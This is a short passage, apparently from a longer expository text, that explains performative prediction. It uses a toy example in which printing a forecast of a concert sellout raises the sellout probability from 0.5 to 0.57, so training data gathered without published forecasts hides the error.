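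Publishing a forecast is a change of this kind. Suppose concerts in the mild town sell out half the time when the newspaper prints no forecast. A model trained on those concerts can learn to forecast 0.5 with almost no regret. Once the newspaper prints that forecast, the probability of a sellout rises to 0.57, and the training data would not have revealed the error.
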